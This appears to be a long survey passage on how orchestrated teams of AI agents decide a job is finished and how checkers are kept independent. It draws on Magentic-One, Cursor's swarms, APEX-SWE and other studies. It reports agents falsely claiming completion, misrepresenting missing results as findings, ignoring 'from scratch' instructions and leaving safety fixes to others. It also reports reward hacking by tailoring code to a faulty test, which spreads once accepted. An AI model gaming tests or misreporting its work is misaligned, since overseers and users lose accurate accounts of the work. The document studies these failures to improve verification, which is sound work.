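Some models also rush to finish when they think they are nearing the limit of their context window. In a follow-up post from March 2026, Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction didn't fix it, so the developers cleared the window and started a fresh agent from a written handoff. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't need the reset. A fresh agent knows only as much of the request as the handoff contains, so the handoff has to include the user's message.

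### Magentic-One's ledgers

One remedy is to ask about the request in every round. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a Microsoft system for tasks that involve websites and files. An orchestrator directs four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. It works like this:

1. The orchestrator writes a *task ledger*, which lists known facts, facts to look up or work out, and educated guesses. It then adds a plan that assigns steps to workers.
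2. In every round, it fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should go next? What should that agent do?
3. If the request is satisfied, the loop ends. If not, the chosen worker acts.
4. Each time the team repeats itself or stalls, a counter goes up. When it exceeds 2, the orchestrator reflects on what went wrong, revises the ledger and the plan, clears the workers' contexts, and starts again.
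5. The run also ends when it reaches a limit on attempts or time. Either way, the orchestrator reviews the whole transcript and gives its answer or its best guess.

Because the first question is about the request rather than the plan, the orchestrator could notice the missing download even after every planned step was complete. But it answers from the ledger and the conversation without opening the product, so a worker's false success report can still lead it to answer yes.

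When Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with one that only picks the next speaker, performance on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, fell by 31%. The replacement had no ledgers, planning, loop detection or explicit instructions for the workers, so the drop can't be attributed only to the question about the request. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now old.

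Later ledgers take two approaches. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator works out the plan with the user, makes the progress ledger for the current step of that plan, and needs the user's approval to change the plan. The user has a chance to notice a missing download before work starts, but the step-by-step checks end with the last step. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps its ledger outside the conversation, where compaction can't damage it. Each entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status, and software checks that every pending entry has an owner. That check would have caught a download task with no owner, but in the workshop run nobody entered the task.

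### Feature lists that start as failing

For the copy of claude.ai, Anthropic had an initial agent expand the user's prompt into a file of more than 200 features before any other agent wrote code. Each entry describes something a user can do and the steps for testing it. The entry for the "New Chat" button has five steps, ending with a check that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Every entry starts out marked as failing. Each later session makes incremental progress and leaves notes for the next one.

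Marking every entry as failing at the start matters because the work then counts as incomplete by default. Even if the project looks good, a new session will find, say, 60 entries still marked as failing, a warning that a plan with closed subtasks would not give. The file also survives repeated compactions and fresh starts. However, it lists only the requirements the first agent noticed in the prompt, and models often miss some when they write such lists.

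Anthropic's March 2026 system uses three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds it, and an evaluator operates the running application through a browser. Before each stretch of work, the generator and the evaluator agree on what counts as done. From a one-sentence request for a video game maker, the planner produced 16 features across ten stretches of work, and the third stretch alone had 27 criteria. A single agent given the same prompt built an application that looked right at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to input. This comparison used one run of each system, and the full system cost over 20 times as much.

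With Opus 4.6, the developers dropped the separate stretches and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. They then asked for a browser-based music production program. In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but found that several core functions were display-only. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls, although the specification explicitly called for them. After repairs, the evaluator found in a second report that the record button still didn't capture sound. An orchestrator that checked only whether subtasks were closed could easily have marked the record button as finished.

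The evaluator here checked the work against the specification, not the user's original sentence. The planner had instructions to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, so the evaluator may insist on things the user never wanted. It also can't notice when the planner left out something the user asked for. A final check needs to compare the result with both the original sentence and the specification.

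### Refusing to let the agent stop

Under either of Anthropic's designs, an agent can still ignore the list and stop. The `/goal` command in Claude Code takes the decision away from it. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Claude starts working towards it. After each turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small model, which returns one of three verdicts with a reason:

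- *Not yet met*: Claude takes another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- *Met*: the goal ends as achieved.
- *Impossible*: the goal ends as failed.

If a subagent is still running, the software postpones the check. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, has the same command with the same three outcomes.

This shows an evaluator model the user's wording after every turn, however long the run. But, as with the simplest stop hook, the evaluator has no tools and can judge only what Claude has shown in the conversation. "The organiser can download the list" is a weak condition because Claude can satisfy it just by asserting it. "The test script downloads the list, finds 40 names and exits without an error" is better because the evaluator can look for the script's output.

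Checking after every turn gives an unfinished job many chances to pass by mistake. If the evaluator wrongly returns "met" 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an unfinished job has about a 40% chance of being ended by mistake within ten checks. An evaluator accurate enough for one final check may therefore be too lenient to use after every turn.

The *Ralph loop* is a cruder version. When the agent claims to be finished, a script sends it back and asks whether it really is. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, recommends it against "agentic laziness", where a model finds an excuse to stop partway through a long task. In Mishra-Sharma's sample command, the loop ends after 20 rounds or when the agent writes "DONE", so the agent still decides whether it is finished. The command also restates the target, which is 0.1% accuracy across the entire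 range of parameters. Specifying the entire range matters because Claude spent a while testing only one set of parameters when it built the program, which models the early universe. Its tests could have kept passing even if the program was inaccurate elsewhere in the range.

### Cursor's planners, workers and judge

Wilson Lin of Cursor described a series of experiments in which the power to declare a job finished moved from agent to agent. The main test was building a web browser from scratch.

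According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, the first attempt to build a browser used one agent, Claude Opus 4.5, with repeated prompts to keep going. It lost track of what it was doing and often declared success when far from finished. Lin then tried a group of agents with equal status that claimed tasks through a shared file. They held locks on the file for too long, so 20 agents worked at the speed of one to three. They also preferred small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

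The next design separated the roles:

1. A planner set out the approach and the deliverables that the user's instructions called for.
2. An executor took sole responsibility for achieving the plan and gave tasks to workers.
3. The workers concentrated on their own tasks.
4. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether the job was complete or needed another cycle.

Lin's January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system of planners, workers and a judge in which each new cycle started fresh. Lin credits the combination of roles with solving most of the coordination problems, but says the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision. A planner that starts fresh has no old plan to rely on, so it presumably has to compare the instructions with the current code.

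This design was slow, because each cycle waited for the slowest worker, and it couldn't adjust the plan midway. Cursor therefore let the executor do the planning too. Agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion, so Cursor also removed the judge to keep the system simple. The executor then began to sleep at random, stop running agents, merge work badly and claim completion too early. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs at once, including deciding whether the loop was done. Cursor changed several things together, so removing the judge can't be shown to have caused the early claims, though the order of events suggests it may have.

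In the design Cursor settled on by February, a root planner is responsible for all of the user's instructions and writes no code. It can delegate part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Workers know nothing about the larger system. Each sends a single report, including its concerns and any deviations from the task, to the planner that requested the work. A planner that believes it has finished still receives these reports, looks at the latest code and can plan more work. Lin doesn't list a separate judge in this design, so the root planner, which has the full instructions, is best placed to check the result against them.

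Cursor also dropped its integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged everyone's changes. It had become a bottleneck because hundreds of workers depended on it, and Lin found that the workers could handle conflicts themselves. Requiring every change to be fully correct caused similar trouble, because one small error could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin suggests tolerating a small, steady error rate and having an agent clean up a snapshot before release.

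Cursor's agents wrote over a million lines of code for a browser in about a week. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, notes that when Cursor announced the browser, the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor fixed both problems within days. Willison then built the browser and found that it rendered pages legibly and mostly correctly, with obvious glitches. Cursor hadn't intended the browser for outside use, but a final check from a user's perspective would have started with building it.

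The agents also used some outside libraries, although their instructions said to build from scratch. Lin considers this an oversight in the instructions, and the instructions for a later run corrected it by naming the forbidden libraries. Re-reading "from scratch" might have led an agent to question its use of libraries, but the agent couldn't have learned from the phrase which ones Cursor would allow. Lin also warns that specific lists narrow an agent's attention and lower the priority of whatever they omit. That is a valid objection to feature lists and a reason to keep consulting the request itself.

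In July, Lin described a rebuilt system in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Several reviewers examine the work from different angles, some with the worker's whole transcript and others with only the code. Planners record design decisions in shared documents so that two of them don't settle the same question differently. A merging agent is back in a narrower role, stepping in only when changes conflict.

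Cursor had its old and new systems each rebuild the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new system eventually passed the whole suite. Lin suspects that the layered reviews contributed a lot, but the comparison is between two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reviews. None of the three posts reports a controlled comparison of the same run with and without a judge or any other check on completion.

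### How integration tasks fail in APEX-SWE

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often agents skip the last comparison with the original request. In its 100 integration tasks, an agent has to connect services such as a customer database, a shop and an email server. The agents worked alone, and each run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after an hour. The best of the eleven models, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 50.7% of the time.

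Kottamasu and colleagues attribute 52% of the failures to insufficient verification, mostly in runs where the agent never ran a test script, skipped the final check, or stalled. In one run, GPT-5.2 Codex had to find products low on stock and send an alert. Its script passed five of seven tests, but the email it sent reported three products instead of six. To catch the error, the agent needed to query the shop's stock and compare the count with its email, not just re-read the request.

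Another 14% of failures came from not meeting the exact specification. In one case, the agent confirmed that seven welcome emails had gone out, but their subject and text didn't match the required template. Re-reading the request could catch this kind of failure.

Successful agents often wrote the requirements as a numbered list before coding and then checked the outputs against it. Kottamasu and colleagues see this habit as the main cause of success. They base this on reading sampled runs, with models helping to review them, so they can't separate the effect of the habit from the general ability of the models that have it. Failed runs took more steps on average than successful ones (59.6 against 44.9), so agents didn't fail simply by stopping too soon.

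### Testing re-reading by itself

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of re-reading the request. The closest is a control in *Mingbird* (2026), a study of software that helps small open models complete tasks. The software can reject a completion when a check fails. To test whether one sentence would work as well, the researchers reran 18 tasks with an added instruction to re-read the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing.

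The one-sentence reminder produced no detectable gain. Mean scores fell by 0.044 with Mingbird and 0.047 with a second agent program, rose by 0.054 with a third, and stayed at 0.029 with a fourth. A score as low as 0.029 suggests the model could hardly do the tasks, in which case no reminder would help. The reminder also combined re-reading with verifying, and it came at the start of the task, where the model could lose track of it along with everything else.

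A proper test would save the state of many runs at the moment when the orchestrator first tries to finish. Some of the saved results should be complete, and others should lack a requirement that the plan dropped. Each state would then continue in four ways:

| Version | What the orchestrator receives | What the comparison reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing, and the run ends | The starting point |
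| B | "Check whether the job is finished" | The effect of a second look |
| C | The same sentence and the orchestrator's own plan | The effect of a reminder |
| D | The same sentence and the user's original message | The effect of the request itself, compared with B and C |

Versions B to D would need the same tools and the same limit on further steps. Hidden tests written from the request would show how many omissions the orchestrator repaired, and how many complete results it damaged by continuing.

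Such a test needs more than 18 tasks. Two independent groups need about 385 runs each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Continuing every version from the same saved state reduces the number of runs needed. About 155 states are enough if D succeeds where C fails in 15% of them and C succeeds where D fails in 5%.

### Checks that never let a run end

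A check that stops an agent from finishing too early can also keep it running indefinitely. Lin acknowledged in a January post that agents sometimes ran for far too long. In the SQLite experiment, one of the old system's runs accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, and GPT-5.6 Sol spiraled out of control so badly that Cursor left it out of the comparison.

*CANDID* (2026) measured the trade-off with agents that operate a computer through its screen. When an agent proposes to stop, the software samples several candidate actions and accepts the stop only if all of them agree. This redirected about half of the proposed stops. False successes fell from 241 to 172 on average, and accuracy rose from 26.1% to 30.6%, but more runs hit the step limit. Requiring only a majority redirected 5.5% of the stops and barely helped. The paper presents unanimity as a filter against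 hasty stops, not as a reliable test of completion.

Preventing an agent from stopping early doesn't make it able to finish the task. In *Back to Basics* (2026), an agent trained to use websites tended to stop early. After the researchers removed the stopping step from its training, it used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96% of runs, but its success rate did not change significantly. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that an agent must present evidence before it may stop. When started from deliberately incomplete states, agents under the rule stopped too early in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under an ordinary controller. But on three kinds of fault that were new to the system, the rule led to 31 properly supported completions out of 36, compared with 30 under the ordinary controller.

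Sometimes an agent should stop before the job is done. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analytical tasks in which an earlier step has failed, so continuing would be a mistake. GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped in 79% of these cases, up from 23%, when it was told that a justified stop counts as completion. But it correctly continued on 67% of the other tasks, down from 82%.

Agents can also finish the work without declaring it done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) rescored the runs of models acting in simulated environments as if every run had ended with a report of success. This raised two models' benchmark scores by 10.0 and 11.7 points, because they had reached the goal without reporting it. It lowered the other models' scores.

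A stopping rule needs a way to end the run even when the work isn't finished. Claude Code returns control to the user if Claude goes several turns without using a tool, and Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. The "impossible" verdict covers conditions that can't be met, such as receiving a confirmation when the real email service isn't available. Without that verdict or a limit, the orchestrator could keep rewriting working email code. When a run ends this way, the orchestrator should give the user the requirement table with the open rows marked, so that nobody assumes the job is finished.

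## Keeping the checker independent of the work it checks

A checker that runs on every result and sees the user's request can still pass bad work. It may run on the same model as the worker and make the same mistake, or it may overrate output that resembles its own. In a team of agents, it may leave checking the whole product to another agent, or go along with the verdict of an earlier check.

### Errors that the worker and the checker share

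A checker that reads "signs up" the way the email worker did will see a confirmation arrive and approve the faulty page.

Such coincidences can be counted when questions have fixed answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among the questions both models got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

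| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions they both missed.

These rates don't directly give the share of errors that a checker would pass. Suppose a checker solves each question itself and accepts the worker's answer if the two match. If it also misses half of the questions the worker got wrong (an invented figure) and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it passes 30% of the worker's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would pass 17%.

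Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to a checker's job. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from a human's ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Polling more models doesn't remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right over 99% of the time.

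The results are better for judges that follow a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, 16.1% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures measure something different from the leaderboard figures, since two judges that both give the wrong yes-or-no verdict always agree. Still, the low overlap suggests that a judge from another developer would often object to work that the first one wrongly approved.

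### What each way of separating the checker contributes

The usual advice is to run the checker on a different model. On the Helm leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has many open models, a shared developer and a shared architecture together added about 14 points, and accuracy added about 5. Switching developers may therefore help little when both models are among the strongest.

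The one direct comparison here found no clear difference. *RubricRefine* normally uses the same model to write a program and check it, which gave a success rate of 85.2% with GPT-4.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker, the rate was 86.1%. This was a single pairing with three trials, ranging from 83.3% to 89.6%, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A simpler option is to use the same model but give the checker a fresh context window. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that this adds no new information and only changes how a model with limited attention processes the information it has. A fresh context should therefore help with a requirement the model lost track of in a long conversation, but not with something the model wrongly believes.

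A fresh checker can look for new information even when it runs on the same model as the worker. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists what such a checker can do better than the worker: compare several attempts at the same task, focus entirely on one claim, look up the source for that claim, and use a checklist built from earlier failures. The worker had the same tools but no reason to use them on that claim.

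The worker shouldn't decide whether the check happens. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave mathematics agents corrupted tool results. Accuracy fell most for agents without verification, and mandatory reflection reduced the loss substantially. Under another policy, the agent could choose to ask a fresh copy of the model that hadn't seen its working. An agent that trusts a corrupted result has little reason to ask, so it is safer for the surrounding software to start the checker.

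The checker can also work without the worker's explanation. Most of Advani's judges did slightly better without the agent's closing message, and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* hides the answer from the model that writes the final conditions. An explanation can conceal a mistake. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A checker with the write-up could confirm the 22% figure and approve, while one with only the settings and raw outputs would have to work out for itself why answers were missing.

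| Measure | What it can help with | What gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different model | Mistakes typical of one developer's models | Mistakes that strong models have in common |
| Fresh context | Requirements lost in a long conversation | False beliefs built into the model |
| No explanation from the worker | A persuasive account of faulty work | A misreading that the checker arrives at by itself |
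| New evidence from the product or the source | Any of the above, if the check looks in the right place | Faults in places that nobody inspects |

For the sign-up page, running the 41-person script would probably be a more independent check than having a different model read the code, because the count of 41 confirmations doesn't depend on how either model understands "signs up".

*Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test for a particular pairing of worker and checker. It gives each checker wrong answers from every model, without naming the model that wrote them, and compares the acceptance rates. A checker that accepts many wrong answers from every model is lenient. If it accepts its own model's wrong answers more often than other models', after adjusting for how convincing each model's errors are in general, its errors are linked to that model's. An orchestrator's developer could run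 the same test on saved failures from past jobs.

### Models that prefer their own output

Some checks compare two versions, for example when an orchestrator decides whether to keep a worker's draft or its own rewrite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and they also preferred their own output to better human work. If the workshop organiser had supplied a confirmation text, an orchestrator with that tendency might replace it with a worse one and record the change as an improvement.

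A model may rank its own answer first because it is biased or because the answer is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separated these explanations by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even models whose answers rarely came first.

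Hiding which model wrote each answer didn't reduce self-preference. Judges that could see this were slightly less biased, by about 8%, than judges that couldn't. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias either. A plausible reason is that a model writes what it takes to be true and well put, then recognises those qualities when it reads the answer again. If so, self-preference is partly another form of shared error.

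A model's bias towards its own output can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text about images, and all of them favoured their own output. Among models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 pairings of one model judging another also showed a preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce the bias and could make it worse.

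The effect isn't universal. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used frontier models to grade answers that included their own and found no strong pattern of favouritism. Its judges decided whether an answer failed, while the medical judges ranked answers against each other. That difference might matter, but neither study tested it. When choosing between versions, the cautious approach is to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of them, and to ask which version meets each requirement before asking which is better.

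### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A separate reviewer helps little if every agent assumes that another agent is responsible for the complete product. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

In their main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

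A single agent did the whole job in one condition, while in the other a project manager split it into eight modules for eight coders, much as an orchestrator does. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap in several ways:

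- *Group chat.* All nine agents could post questions and problems in one channel.
- *Review.* No module counted as finished until a reviewer approved it. The reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager. In a second version, their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system.
- *Responsibility.* Every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole, or coders had to report concerns to the manager, or the manager named one coder as safety lead. The lead could change any file.
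- *Safety document.* The manager wrote a specification for the safety of the whole system before splitting the job, and every coder received it.

None of the review arrangements reliably closed the gap, nor did making everyone responsible or sending concerns to the manager. The table gives the gain in safety score, in percentage points, over a team with none of these measures.

| Model | Group chat | Document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Single agent, no team |
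| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 | 4.7 |

Only the combination of a document and a lead helped every model substantially. But a higher score doesn't mean a better program, because a program that treats everyone would catch every case and cost $4,000 per patient. Some of the gains may come from extra caution.

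To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. It noted whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen that the program missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Reading another agent's report didn't count as a test. Mythos Preview teams tested the program less often than a single agent did, noticed the missed cases less often, and were less likely to fix the program once they had noticed. Some agents left the fix to another agent, argued that none was needed, or said nothing.

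Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Between runs that were alike in testing, finding and fixing, the difference was 3.9 points. These behaviours therefore seem to explain most of the gap, though this isn't a causal estimate because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The safety document didn't raise the rate of testing, but it apparently led coders to make more cautious choices within their own modules.

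The result was weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. The gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. Adding only the lead raised scores by an insignificant 1.5 points on average, adding only the document raised them by 5.3, and adding both raised them by 8.5, compared with 12.4 for using a single agent. Agents noticed the harm in only about 7% of ordinary team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and a lead can't fix a problem that no one has noticed. In a third set of tasks, Opus 4.1 teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An ethics lead from outside the chain of delegation raised their scores above the single agent's, and adding a document raised them further.

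These tasks involve trade-offs rather than missing features, but R5 was left out of the sign-up page for a similar reason, since no worker was responsible for the whole page. The equivalent remedy is to give every worker the requirement table and name one agent that must run the whole page and may change any part of it. That agent becomes an author once it edits the code, so a checker that made none of the changes should run the final test. Using a different model for the checker would be sensible, because every team in the study, including its reviewers, ran on a single model, and shared errors may be one reason review failed.

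### Cheating that spreads after a check accepts it

A wrong approval can also change what the other agents do next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated if they tailored their code to pass the faulty test.

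Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code, and software marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

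Agents could start cheating without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop copying, and most agents still copied one that the record labelled "rejected". A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat also cheated (34%). Workers cheated at about the same rate in the first round, when the record was empty, so this experiment doesn't establish that seeing a rejected cheat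 made workers more likely to cheat. But catching the cheat clearly didn't bring the rate back down to the 7% seen in agents working alone.

Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. One is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. The other is that the code shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

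Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. When the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Starting with a fresh context also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

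The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may not hold for other Claude models or settings. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a test that honest work couldn't pass, though an ordinary job may have no such test.

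The lesson for an orchestrator is to control what enters the shared folder. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the workers can't see. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record is a natural next step, but nobody has yet tested whether it stops the copying. It also seems wise to hide earlier approvals from a second reviewer until it has given its own verdict, though Vaid's experiments measured how workers respond to an "accepted" label, not how reviewers do.

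### What a checker misses when it knows too little

Each of these separations also removes information that a checker may need. Suppose the organiser, answering a question halfway through the job, says that couples who share an email address may both come. A checker that has only the opening message will find two entries for one address, apply R2 ("nobody can sign up twice"), and reject a correct page.

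Published measurements of false objections don't isolate missing context as a cause. The nearest evidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, which found that frontier judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion or by adding demands that the rubric didn't contain, such as particular wording. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, including conditions that didn't apply to the case. These judges had the rubric, so missing context can't be the only source of false objections.

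An independent checker that is weaker than the worker may send back the worker's best work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it scored models more accurate than itself too low, because it marked a correct answer wrong whenever it had got that question wrong itself.

Adding checkers increases false rejections unless the rule for combining their verdicts is strict. If two independent checkers each catch 70% of faulty results and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones, then rejecting a result when either checker objects catches 91% of faulty results but rejects 19% of sound ones. Requiring both to object lowers false rejections to 1% but catches only 49% of faulty results.

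Checking in two passes keeps most of the benefit of separating the checker from the worker. The checker first reaches a verdict without seeing the worker's account, then sends only its objections to the worker for a reply.

| Information | When the checker receives it |
| --- | --- |
| The user's original request and every later message from the user | From the start |
| The merged result, a way to run it, and the sources it relies on | From the start |
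| Limits of the test environment, such as a missing email service | From the start |
| The worker's explanation of its choices | After the first verdict, and only for the points in dispute |
| Verdicts from other checkers | After the first verdict |

This order is an inference from the studies above, and none of them tested it. In the second pass, the checker should withdraw an objection only on evidence it can open or run itself. Otherwise, the worker's explanation will sway it. For example, if the worker replies that the user allowed shared addresses, the checker has to find the message where the user allowed them.

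## Measuring whether a checking stage is worth its cost

A checking stage uses tokens and time, and it rejects some sound work. Two rates describe what it gives in return. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of faulty results that it rejects. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound results that it rejects. The outcome also depends on *p*, the share of merged results that were sound before the check. The share of accepted results that are sound is then:

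*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

Suppose a system produces 100 merged results, of which 60 are sound. Two possible stages each reject 10% of the sound results, but one catches far more of the faulty ones:

| | No check | *c* = 25%, *f* = 10% | *c* = 70%, *f* = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound results accepted | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Faulty results accepted | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Sound share of accepted results | 60% | 64% | 82% |

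If *c* equals *f*, the sound share stays at 60% however much the stage rejects, because its verdicts carry no information.

When the work improves, sound results make up a larger share of what the better stage rejects. If 95 of the 100 results are sound, it rejects about 13, of which 9 or 10 are sound. A stage that was useful with one generation of models may mostly reject good work from the next.

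Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured both rates on tau2-bench, the customer-service tasks that Advani also used. After each run, the model that had served the customer read at most the last eight messages, without access to the database, and decided whether the job was complete. In the retail tasks it rejected 83 of 137 faulty runs (61%) and 16 of 92 sound ones (17%), so the share of sound runs rose from 40% of all runs to 58% of those accepted. In the airline tasks it rejected 61% of the faulty runs but also 7 of the 17 sound ones, and the share rose only from 29% to 38%. Some of the faulty runs may have ended with the agent admitting failure, which is easy to catch.

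The check added less than a cent per run, so the sound work it held back probably mattered more than the expense. If accepting a faulty result does harm *L* and rejecting a sound one does harm *W*, the retail check prevented 83*L* of harm and caused 16*W*. It was worth running unless a wrong rejection does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong acceptance. The check also ran after the agent had issued refunds and cancelled orders, which a rejection doesn't reverse.

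A checking stage can have a high sound share and still reject many good results. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes the verifier for a task. It reports that on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, these verifiers rejected 89% of damaged solutions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are known to be correct. The best competing system accepted 52%. At the *Veritas* rates, about 86% of the accepted results in the 100-result example would be sound, but the stage would reject 33 of the 60 good ones.

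### Counting unmet goals instead of defects

The formula works only if "faulty" means failing the parent goal. Suppose a batch of work contains 80 small defects, such as slow queries and badly named functions, and 20 unmet goals. A reviewer that finds 76 of the small defects and 5 of the unmet goals has caught 81% of all the problems but only 25% of the unmet goals. With 81% as the catch rate, the formula would predict that 88% of accepted results are sound, when the true share is 64%. By the same standard, the reviewer raises a false alarm if it rejects a page over a badly named function when the page does everything the user wanted.

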